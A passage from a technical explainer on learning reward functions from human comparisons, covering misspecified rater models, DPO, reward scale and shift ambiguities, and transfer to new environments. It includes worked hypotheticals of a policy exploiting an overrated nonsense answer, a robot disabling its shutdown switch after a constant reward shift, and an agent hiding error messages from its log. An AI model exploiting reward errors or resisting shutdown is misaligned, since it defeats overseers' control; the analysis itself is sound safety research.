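Whoever selects the pairs can make any of the three routes rank first without changing the rater's preferences. If k and i are rarely compared, the model predicts that the rater prefers i to k 83% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. More data won't correct this error unless the mix of pairs changes.

### Do small errors in the model stay small?

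A close fit to the choices doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one. In the original gamble, with a prize of 11 and a loss of 10, a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 picks safe over winning only about once in 60,000 choices. Suppose the rater also slips once in every 10,000 choices, but only on this pair. The rater now picks safe about once in 8,600 choices. The divergence between the real choice probability and the Boltzmann one is only about 0.00013, but a learner that doesn't allow for slips infers a prize of 9.1. Since this is less than the loss of 10, safe is the best action under the learned reward.

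Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two results about assuming the wrong model when learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches a person act. The pessimistic result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, yet the squared error in the learned reward's parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. These changes hardly affect the overall probabilities, but the learner's fit depends only on behaviour at those actions. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that a demonstrator would differ from the model at exactly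 those actions.

Hong and colleagues' optimistic result adds the condition that, as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the demonstrator and the model, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in their simulations or in a test with human demonstrations.

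The same reasoning applies to comparisons if we treat each choice as a demonstration with two possible actions. For a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 who picks the better option with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). For leads of up to 1.2, as between winning and safe in reward A, the curvature is at least 0.18, so the bound is about 11 times the divergence. For leads of up to 11, the curvature can be as low as 0.000017, and the bound is about 120,000 times the divergence. This is why a rare slip could reverse the conclusion in the original gamble. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also warns that the loss in performance may be considerable when choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

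A large error in the model can leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. *Human irrationality*, which also concerns demonstrations, found that this could happen in simulations of people with systematic biases when the learner assumed only Boltzmann errors. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner then infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave much better results, even when the learner was wrong about the strength of the bias.

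### Exact conditions for robustness

Let f be the assumed rater model and g the real one, each a function from reward functions to data. If the true reward function is R, the learner sees g(R) and settles on some R' with f(R') = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R' is equivalent to R, for instance by having the same optimal policies. They also require that f would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that g never produces data that f rules out. They prove that a model f meeting the requirement about correct use is robust to a different model g exactly when

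g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the real person has to behave just as the assumed person would with an equivalent reward function.

Skalse and Abate apply this to three common models of demonstrators:

| Assumed demonstrator | When the learner still finds the right optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
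|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The real one takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximises reward plus entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |
| Always optimal | Never | Never |

The condition holds for any kind of data, including comparisons. Let f be a Boltzmann rater who judges by return and g one who judges by regret, with the same known β and γ, and let t replace each reward function with its optimal advantage. Then g(R) = f(t(R)), and t preserves the ranking of all policies because it combines shaping with successor redistribution. If the rater compares segments of every length, the return model also determines the reward well enough when it is correct, so it is fully robust to regret-based choices. If all segments have the same fixed length, the return model is not fully robust, because a constant shift in the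 reward could change the best policy even if the model were correct. This agrees with Knox and colleagues' grid-world results.

The regret model isn't robust to return-based choices, even when the comparisons include segments of every length. In the gamble, a rater who chooses by return prefers winning to losing, a preference the regret model rules out.

Skalse and Abate also consider a learner that has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. If potential shaping never changes the data under a model, that model isn't robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for successor redistribution and wrong transition probabilities. These results apply to all three models in the table and to the regret rater. With one-step clips, however, a learner that makes such a mistake about a regret rater can still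 find the right policies if it plans with the same wrong values it used for fitting. The errors in fitting and planning then cancel, so correcting only one of them later could make the agent worse.

These conditions are strict, since even a slightly different set of optimal policies counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct values would usually give similar policies. Their later, longer treatment adds results based on the distance between reward functions.

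### Wrong assumptions about the options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

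Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that learned from demonstrations in grid worlds with lava but were wrong about which options the person had. They measured how much return each robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was 0 for every type of mistake, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's plan. The average loss was by far the highest, at 2.06, when the robot assumed the person had the best option, which they lacked, and also overlooked some options they did have. When the robot made only the first mistake and included all of the person's real options, the average was only 0.23.

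The worst failures occur when the person picks the better of two bad options. Suppose both of their routes are long and cross lava, and they take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes they could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, it infers that they like long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. If the options it assumes also include the even worse route they rejected, it has some evidence against this conclusion. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

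Some mistakes about which set of options the person chose from cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from the real set and the assumed set, swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore 0 when the original and swapped cases are equally likely.

With comparisons, the learner has a record of which two options the rater was shown, so this kind of mistake is less likely. The mistake can still happen if the rater doesn't take in both options, for example because they read only the first few lines of a long answer.

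## What do these results mean for language models trained on comparisons?

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons one prompt at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use the Bradley–Terry rule to fit a reward model to many such choices. The reward model is a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores.

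When raters compare two answers to the same prompt, the prompt is the initial state, each whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends after it. Return, regret and change in expected return then lead to the same choices, as they do for any two complete trajectories from the same state when nothing is random. If two answers are worth 2 and 1 and the best possible answer is worth 5, the regrets are 3 and 4, so the better answer leads by 1 whether raters judge return or regret. These comparisons therefore can't show which quantity raters judge, but learning the reward function doesn't require knowing this, provided that raters judge each answer as if nothing follows it.

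### A separate shift for each prompt

Raters don't compare answers to different prompts, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no choice probability. The number added can differ from prompt to prompt. If β is known and the comparisons connect all the answers to each prompt, exact choice probabilities determine the reward up to these shifts. A shift of f(x) is potential-based shaping with a potential of −f(x) at prompt x and 0 after the answer.

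Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts don't change the policy that fine-tuning aims for. Developers want high scores, but they also want the model to stay close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt, they therefore maximise

average of r(x, y) − η × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_ref)

Many papers write β for the weight η, which has nothing to do with the rater's β. The best policy is

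π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/η) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the objective for any policy equals η ln Z(x) minus η times that policy's divergence from this one. No policy can change Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of 0 when the two policies are the same. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/η), so the shift cancels.

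A shift can still make training harder. Reinforcement learning estimates from samples how to adjust the policy, and Rafailov and colleagues note that some shifts in a prompt's scores can make these estimates vary a lot. Some developers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the score of a human-written answer.

### The scale of the reward

The scale of the rewards affects the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and η is 0.5. The trained policy then makes the better answer exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, so its probability is 0.88. If both rewards double, the ratio becomes exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and the probability rises to 0.98. Adding 10 to both rewards instead of doubling them leaves the probability at 0.88.

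Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. That dependence on differences doesn't make the reward "scale-free", as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says. The scale is ambiguous only when β is unknown, and developers can then compensate by tuning η.

A single η can't compensate if raters are more consistent on some prompts than on others. Suppose the true gap is 1 on two prompts, but the raters have β = 2 on a factual question and β = 0.5 on a request for a poem. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 and 0.5. With η = 0.5 and two answers that start out equally likely, the better one gets a probability of 0.98 on the factual question and 0.73 on the poem, although the true gap would give 0.88 on both.

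Some training methods discard the scale of the reward. *T2SPO* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the developer samples several attempts at one task, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1 and 0 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 2 and 0. This removes any shift or change of scale that applies to a whole task. It also removes real differences in how much the choice between attempts matters, because scores of 1.01 and 1 become almost exactly +1 and −1 too.

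### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use the freedom to shift the reward to avoid fitting a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives

r(x, y) = η ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + η ln Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is expensive because it adds up over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers. A rater with β = 1 prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where

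d = η ln(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − η ln(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, without reinforcement learning. In effect, it picks the one reward function in each set of equivalent ones for which Z(x) = 1. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the policy of 0.88 and 0.12 corresponds to rewards of 0.28 and −0.72. Starting from rewards of 11 and 10 gives the same 0.28 and −0.72. Every set of equivalent reward functions contains one with Z(x) = 1, so DPO does not rule out any pattern of choices that the Bradley–Terry model can produce.

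But fixing Z(x) doesn't make up for missing comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and raters compare only the first two, with a lead of 1 for the first. With η = 0.5, a policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.09 and 0.21 fits their choices exactly. So does one with 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66, which mostly gives an answer that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same gap in its data, but it samples new answers during training. According to a theorem that Raheja and Pochhi summarise, methods like DPO need data that cover the answers of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs data that cover only those of the best one.

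The dataset may also contain just one choice for each pair. A flexible enough model then fits the data best when the gap between the two answers' rewards is infinite, just as the best-fitting rating for an undefeated chess player is infinite. DPO therefore pushes the probability of the rejected answer towards 0, whatever η is. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, avoids this by using a fixed, finite gap as its target.

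*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO's reasoning to the steps within an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. DPO's score for an answer is then a sum over its tokens, and each term is the token's optimal advantage, including the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Comparisons of complete answers, like those of other complete trajectories, are unaffected by potential shaping, which also leaves the advantages unchanged. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine each token's advantage but not its reward.

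With real data, the advantages depend on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The scores from a DPO-trained model identified both errors. This is encouraging, but it is based on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

### Scores for different prompts

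The shift matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose that two answers to a maths question are worth 4 and 3, two answers to a vague request are worth 2 and 1, and a developer wants to keep the best two of the four as training data. If the reward function scores both maths answers 3 too low, the four scores are 1, 0, 2 and 1. It still ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but among all four it puts the answer worth 2 first and the answer worth 3 last.

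*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how well reward models make such selections. People had rated about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and each of six open reward models selected the 30% it scored highest. The selected sets had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt preserves every ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

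The levels that these models gave to prompts therefore contained useful information, even in the three models trained on comparisons, although the comparisons didn't require this. Presumably a network that uses the same weights for every prompt carries over some of what it learns about good answers from one prompt to another. The levels aren't reliable, though. On a second dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in the models' scores but essentially none of the variation in human ratings.

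Absolute ratings can supply the missing level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical networks with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. Without the average, the larger network ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average. The benefit of including the average may not carry over to a language model trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test with a different filtering method, the researchers found no difference in the resulting model.

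Absolute thresholds have the same weakness. A cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the first dataset kept 26–35% in the other half, but 46–60% in the second dataset for five of the six models. Some of this increase may reflect real differences in the answers, since those in the second dataset came from other sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a score from a Bradley–Terry reward model is not a probability that the answer is right. Uses such as blocking unsafe answers or passing hard questions to another model require converting scores to probabilities, which requires data other than comparisons.

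### Conversations

In a conversation, an answer affects what the user writes next, so return and regret come apart again. Suppose that a user makes an ambiguous request. The assistant can guess what the user means, which turns out right half the time and ends the conversation with a reward of 1 or 0. Or it can ask a question first, which costs 0.1 but always leads to a right answer worth 1 on the next turn. Without discounting, guessing is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9. A rater with β = 1 sees only the assistant's first message:

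| Rater judges by | Guess | Ask first | Rater prefers asking | Response with the higher fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return of this turn | 0.5 | −0.1 | 35% | Guess |
| Regret | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | Ask first |

Knox and colleagues (2023) argue that the regret model makes better sense of standard fine-tuning. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT collected comparisons of single responses, then trained the model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn without regard to later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the scores are rewards, Knox and colleagues see no justification for ignoring later turns, because rewards in a conversation should add up. If raters judge by regret, the scores are optimal advantages, and the response with the highest advantage is the best one for the whole conversation. The discount factor then makes no difference. Adding a constant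 to the scores of all responses to a prompt is also harmless, because the model only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

The program and the resulting chatbot are the same under both readings. The correct reading depends on whether raters think ahead. The delivery experiment suggests that people think ahead when they watch a van on a map, but predicting a user's next message is a different task. If raters look only at the response on the screen, they will teach the assistant to guess.

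Adding up the scores over several turns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the rater judges each turn by its return and the learner sets the average score for each prompt to 0. On the first turn, guessing gets +0.3 and asking gets −0.3. On the second turn, a right answer gets +0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5. Asking and then answering correctly totals 0.2, while guessing totals 0.3, so the assistant guesses, although the true return of asking is higher by 0.4. The shift for the second prompt no longer cancels, because only the plan that asks reaches that prompt. Advantages with the wrong level can mislead a planner in the same way, as they did in the corridor.

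### Learning from longer stretches of behaviour

Contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly to the choices of a regret rater, doesn't need a single-turn setting. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action and both segments start in the same state. In general, the segments can have many steps and start in different states, since the regret of a flawless segment is 0 wherever it begins. A developer could ask raters to compare excerpts from two different conversations, if they can judge how well the assistant handled each one.

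Most of the evidence for the method comes from simulated raters who follow the regret model. When each 64-step clip appeared in only one comparison, the method did better than earlier methods on five of six robot-arm tasks. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots. The method beat one that learns a reward first on three of the four datasets in this test, but on the fourth it scored 48 and the other method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the fourth dataset's single rater followed a rule fixed in advance instead of judging by regret.

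One can also apply DPO to whole conversations, but *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, warns that the normalising factor then no longer cancels between the two trajectories. One reason is that users' replies are unpredictable, which brings luck into the return. The sum of η ln(π/π_ref) over all the assistant's turns equals the return, minus the value of the first prompt, minus this luck. The value of the first prompt cancels if both conversations start with it, but the luck doesn't. The assistant's own tokens add no luck, because adding a token to a text has a known result. So applying DPO to whole conversations suits a regret rater, who ignores luck, but not a return rater.

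In the example above, a lucky guess has a return of 1 and asking first has a return of 0.9. When raters see both conversations to the end, a return rater prefers the lucky guess 52% of the time, while a regret rater prefers asking first 60% of the time. Comparing complete conversations therefore doesn't make the two raters agree unless the users' replies are predictable.

Training on comparisons of conversations is still uncommon. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) developed algorithms for feedback on whole conversations, but according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, such comparisons are not yet a common part of training. Recent datasets and methods for agents differ in what they ask the judge to consider:

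- For *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), a program prefers any attempt whose final code passes the tests to any that fails. This is an error-free return rater who gives full credit for luck.
- The instructions for *PADMÉ* (2026) tell annotators to judge two conversations on one named criterion and ignore everything else, so a conversation that fails the task can still win. The choices then reveal a reward for that criterion only.
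- In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), language models rate each attempt from 1 to 5, and the researchers pair attempts with high and low ratings. Keeping only the pairs discards whatever the ratings showed about differences between tasks.
- *OSReward* (2026) asks three people whether each attempt by a computer-using agent passed or failed. Such verdicts give scores a common reference point across tasks, which comparisons within a task can't do.

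Judging a whole attempt also doesn't show which step deserves the credit. *RTPO* (2026) points out that attempts at the same task often reach different situations after a few turns, so a difference in their results reflects earlier turns and later chance as well as the merit of any one turn. Comparing two continuations of the same conversation would remove the effects of earlier turns. Averaging over many continuations, or asking raters to judge the decision instead of the result, would reduce the effect of chance.

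## Which ambiguities matter for safety?

An ambiguity that is harmless in the environment where raters made their comparisons can cause harm elsewhere. The probabilities of outcomes may change, or the agent may find behaviour that no rater has seen. Designers may also use the reward for a purpose that requires more than ranking policies correctly.

### Changed transition probabilities

Reward functions A and C give the same best action when the coin is fair, but not when the chance of winning falls to 0.4, where risky averages −0.12 under A and +0.06 under C. A regret rater's comparisons can't distinguish the two functions while the coin is fair, so even with unlimited comparisons from that rater, the learner can't determine which action is best when the odds change.

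How much can go wrong depends on the stakes. If risky averages 0.1 with a fair coin, then with a chance p of winning it averages

0.1 − (0.5 − p)(w − l)

The regret rater's choices do not constrain w − l at all. When p is 0.4, risky averages +10 if w = −49.4 and l = 49.6, but −10 if w = 50.6 and l = −50.4. Both reward functions fit the choices made with the fair coin.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is possible for any reward function, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target value for each state and action. Some successor redistribution leaves every average unchanged under the old probabilities and produces the target values under the new ones for every state and action where the two sets differ. For each such state and action, the new rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the target. These always have a solution because two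 different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The theorem applies to any data that successor redistribution leaves unchanged, including regret-based choices and the behaviour of optimal or Boltzmann demonstrators. It doesn't apply to a Boltzmann rater who judges by return, since that rater can tell A from C. Judgements of return are therefore more useful for transfer to new odds, although the delivery experiment suggests that people's judgements are closer to regret. Treating regret-based choices as return-based doesn't help, because under A the learner would infer a reward of 0 for risky and −0.1 for safe, whatever the outcome, and would keep playing risky at any odds.

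#### Rewards that ignore the next state

The theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If each action has a single reward, whatever the next state, there is nothing to redistribute. But in the gamble, winning and losing would then be worth the same, and the learner would again play risky at any odds. Skalse and colleagues point out that one can usually add states to a task so that its rewards no longer depend on the next state, but that the data may not cover the added states.

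Potential shaping can also become harmful under this restriction. In the earlier example, a robot leaves a hall through a workshop, with γ = 0.9. One reward function gives 0 for pushing the workshop door and 10 for taking the left exit beyond it. Another gives 9 for pushing the door and 0 for taking the left exit. Suppose the hall also has a side door that ends the episode with a reward of 8.5. Under both functions, the workshop route is best, with a return of 9. If the workshop door jams, so that pushing it leaves the robot in the hall, the first function makes the side door the best choice. Under the second, the robot pushes the jammed door forever, because collecting 9 for every push gives a discounted return of 90.

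If rewards can depend on the next state, shaping stays harmless when the transition probabilities change, because it never changes the ranking of lotteries over trajectories that start in the same state.

Changing the discount factor removes this protection. If γ falls to 0.8 and the workshop door works, the left exit returns 8 under the first function and 9 under the second. The best route is now the side door under the first function but still the workshop under the second. The gap grows with the potential, because shaping with a potential of X in the workshop changes that route's return by X times the difference between the two discount factors.

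#### Do small changes do less damage?

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently they rank policies. They prove that if successor redistribution doesn't affect the data, two reward functions can both fit the data and still be at distance 1 after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. The same is true if shaping doesn't affect the data and the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

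Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function might give 1 for each move. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give an average reward of 1, so they fit the same data. If the robot gets better wheels and always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

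This worst case allows rewards of any size. The smaller the change in the odds, the larger the rewards must be to cause the same loss. For risky to average +10 when the chance of winning is 0.49, losing would have to be worth 495.1. If the learner knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, risky must average between −0.098 and 0.298 at that chance. The best action is still uncertain, but a wrong choice can lose only a little reward. Limits on the size of rewards therefore protect against small changes in the environment much better than the theorem alone suggests.

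### Behaviour missing from the data

Raters can judge only the behaviour they see. In the theorems about return-based comparisons, the rater sees every possible segment, or at least every trajectory that can occur. In practice, raters see only the behaviour that some policy produced, and the learned reward for everything else depends on how the learner generalises.

Missing comparisons constrain the reward function less than missing demonstrations do. If an optimal driver could turn into a side street and never does, the learner can infer that the detour isn't worth taking, but if none of the compared clips shows the side street, the learner can't infer anything about its value. Comparisons are similarly uninformative about what raters can't observe, such as the error messages that Lang and colleagues' agent keeps out of its log.

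Optimisation tends to favour actions in these gaps whose rewards the learner has overestimated. Suppose that 1,000 unseen actions are all worth 0 and that the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors will average about 0, but the largest estimate will typically be about 3.2. An agent that maximises estimated reward over these actions will choose the one with that estimate.

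A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a language model writes a good answer worth 1 half the time, a dull answer worth 0 almost half the time, and a nonsensical answer worth −10 once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the nonsense +10. Its average error is only 0.002 per answer. Fine-tuning with a penalty of weight η for leaving the original model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

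| η | Share of nonsensical answers | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 54% | −5.1 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | −10.0 |

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this effect as an exponential tilt. Evaluating the fine-tuned policy is like evaluating the reward model on the original answers, with exponentially more weight on the high-scoring ones. The table also shows that a strong enough penalty limits the damage, but the policy then learns very little.

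The nonsensical answer isn't strictly an ambiguity, since unlimited comparisons would eventually correct its score, but only about one pair in 5,000 would include it. If the original model could never write a certain answer, no number of comparisons would reveal that answer's value, but the exact optimum would also give it a probability of 0. The danger in this kind of fine-tuning, which penalizes departures from the original model, therefore comes from rare answers. An agent that plans without such a penalty can also exploit behaviour that never occurred in the data.

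*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The book calls the law a useful warning, not a theorem about every reward model. If the reward model had given the nonsense answer its true score, fine-tuning would have made it even rarer.

One response is to keep refitting the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original model's answers doesn't converge to the right parameters for the updated model's answers. The paper's method refits the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the updated model is likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarisation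 and chatbot tasks, which is evidence that the shift in answers causes some of the trouble in real systems. But reweighting adds no new judgements, so in the example with η = 1, the refitted model would depend heavily on about two comparisons in every 10,000. New comparisons of the updated model's own answers would provide more information.

### Ending the episode

Comparisons of equal-length clips from the middle of episodes can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. The sign of that constant can determine whether an agent gets more reward by ending an episode or by prolonging it. This matters for safety if people end an episode by switching the agent off.

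Suppose a robot has finished its work and its supervisor will switch it off after the next step. Waiting gives a reward of 0. The robot can instead disable the switch, which gives −5, and then stand idle forever for 0 per step, so waiting is better by 5. Now add 1 to every reward before shutdown. With γ = 0.9, waiting returns 1, while disabling the switch returns −5 + 10 = 5. The robot disables the switch for any shift above 0.56, even though the shift doesn't change the raters' choices between equal-length clips.

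A large enough negative shift would instead make a working robot switch itself off early, as in the example of the pit. Comparisons from a regret rater, or clips that run past the end of the episode, can determine the level of the reward. Neither requires much data, but someone has to recognise that the level matters. A designer who sets the average reward to 0 by convention is choosing a shift without asking anyone whether the robot should prefer to keep running.

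### Adding rewards and setting limits

The scale of a learned reward matters when a designer adds it to another reward, even though doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Suppose one group of raters judges helpfulness and another judges safety. The helpfulness raters have β = 2, the safety raters have β = 0.5, and the learner assumes β = 1 for both. The learner then doubles all differences in helpfulness and halves all differences in safety. A plan that gains 1 in helpfulness and loses 2 in safety is worse overall by 1, but the learned rewards show a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, so the learner prefers the plan.

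*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose general standards, such as courtesy when driving, stay the same while the goal changes from task to task. The agent has to learn the reward for courtesy and add it to a known reward for the current task, such as parking. If it gives courtesy too little weight, it may park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars. In the paper's setting, where rewards depend only on the state and episodes never end, two reward functions are interchangeable in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. Doubling the courtesy reward is no longer harmless, because the parking reward doesn't double with it.

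A safety limit requires even more information because it needs both a unit and a zero point. Suppose a designer rejects any plan with an expected harm above 1, and a plan's true expected harm is 1.5. If the learner halves the scale, it estimates 0.75 and accepts the plan. Comparisons of complete trajectories also cannot determine a constant added to every return, so even with the right scale, the learner might estimate the harm at 0.5. Absolute ratings or comparisons with a known quantity can provide the unit and zero point.

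A learner may also need a less ambiguous reward when a known limit rules out some actions. If a demonstrator always plays risky, the learner knows the best action but not whether safe or forfeit comes second. If a limit on losses then rules out risky, the learner has no basis for choosing between the other two.

### From theorems to deployed systems

The theorems apply to processes with finitely many states, exact choice probabilities and a known rater model. They show that some reward function fits the data and goes wrong, but a learner may never pick that function. Skalse and Abate discuss a less pessimistic analysis for cases where the true reward function is probably simple and the learner is biased toward simple ones. The guarantees then have to hold only for simple functions.

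A preference for simplicity can still favour the wrong function. In the gamble, suppose the learner is given that w and l average 0.1 and chooses the values with the smallest sum of squares. It sets both to 0.1. This avoids extreme values like 50.6, but winning and losing now have the same reward, so changing the odds doesn't change the expected reward.

The table lists the ambiguities in order of how urgent they seem for deployed systems:

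| What remains undetermined | What follows mathematically | Evidence about practical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour missing from the data | A low average error can go with a very bad policy | Correcting for the change in answers helps language models |
| Rewards for different outcomes of one action | Any change in the odds can reverse the ranking of policies | Mostly an extrapolation |
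| A constant shift | The agent may avoid or hasten the end of an episode | Simulated grid worlds; disabling a switch is an extrapolation |
| Scale | Sums and limits can come out wrong | A consequence of arithmetic whenever β is unknown |

Missing behaviour comes first because it can do harm even if the environment stays the same, and because training pushes the agent towards it. Changed odds are a clear concern for robots that learn in simulation. They matter less for a language model writing a single answer, since adding a word to a text has a known result. They matter more when the model holds a conversation or uses tools, because users and tools may respond differently after deployment. The order of the last two rows depends on the system. The constant shift is more urgent for an agent that can influence its own shutdown, while scale is more urgent for a system that relies on a numerical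 safety limit.

### Combining sources of data

If each of two data sources separates some reward functions that the other doesn't, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either does alone. Skalse and colleagues prove this by noting that a change to the reward leaves the combined data the same only if it leaves both sources the same, and each source rules out some change that the other allows.

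They give the example of Q-values and the returns of complete episodes. Successor redistribution leaves Q-values unchanged but can change returns. Shaping with a potential of 0 at the initial states leaves returns unchanged but can change Q-values. Together, the two sources determine the reward of every reachable transition if γ is below 1. A change that affects neither would have to be both shaping and successor redistribution, so the potential would satisfy

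Φ(s) = γ × (average of Φ(s'))

for every action. The largest absolute value of Φ could then be no more than γ times itself, which is possible only if it is 0.

Even when combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity, the remaining ambiguity can still be too much. Two sources from the same environment may both lack information about a locked room, so combining them leaves the room's rewards undetermined. Skalse and colleagues also find that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

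### Learning from several environments

In the gamble, the learner can remove the ambiguity between A and C by asking a regret rater about two different coins. If A is true and β is known, the choices reveal that risky averages 0.1 with a fair coin and −0.12 with a 40% chance of winning. So

0.5w + 0.5l = 0.1 and 0.4w + 0.6l = −0.12

The only solution is w = 1.2 and l = −1. With three possible outcomes, the learner would need three suitably different sets of odds.

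The environments have to differ enough for the estimates to be useful. If the second average is too high by 0.02, the learner infers w = 1.1 and l = −0.9, which is still close. If the second coin instead wins 49% of the time, the same error makes the learner infer w = 0.2 and l = 0.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the problem for demonstrators who maximise reward plus entropy, with rewards that depend only on the state and action. They show that one policy determines the reward function except for an arbitrary value function V:

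R(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s'))

With ten states and four actions, the formula gives 40 rewards in terms of ten unknowns, the values of V. A second environment gives another formula for the same rewards, with ten more unknowns. Setting the two formulas equal gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward function is known up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 19, one less than the number of unknowns. The same count applies to a Boltzmann regret rater with a known β, whose choices reveal A* instead of α ln π.

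Changing how just one of the ten states behaves in the second environment isn't enough, because it adds at most four constraints on V, one for each action, and leaves at least six numbers free. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures in terms of shaping. The reward function stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same new function. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same environment under two discount factors can also work.

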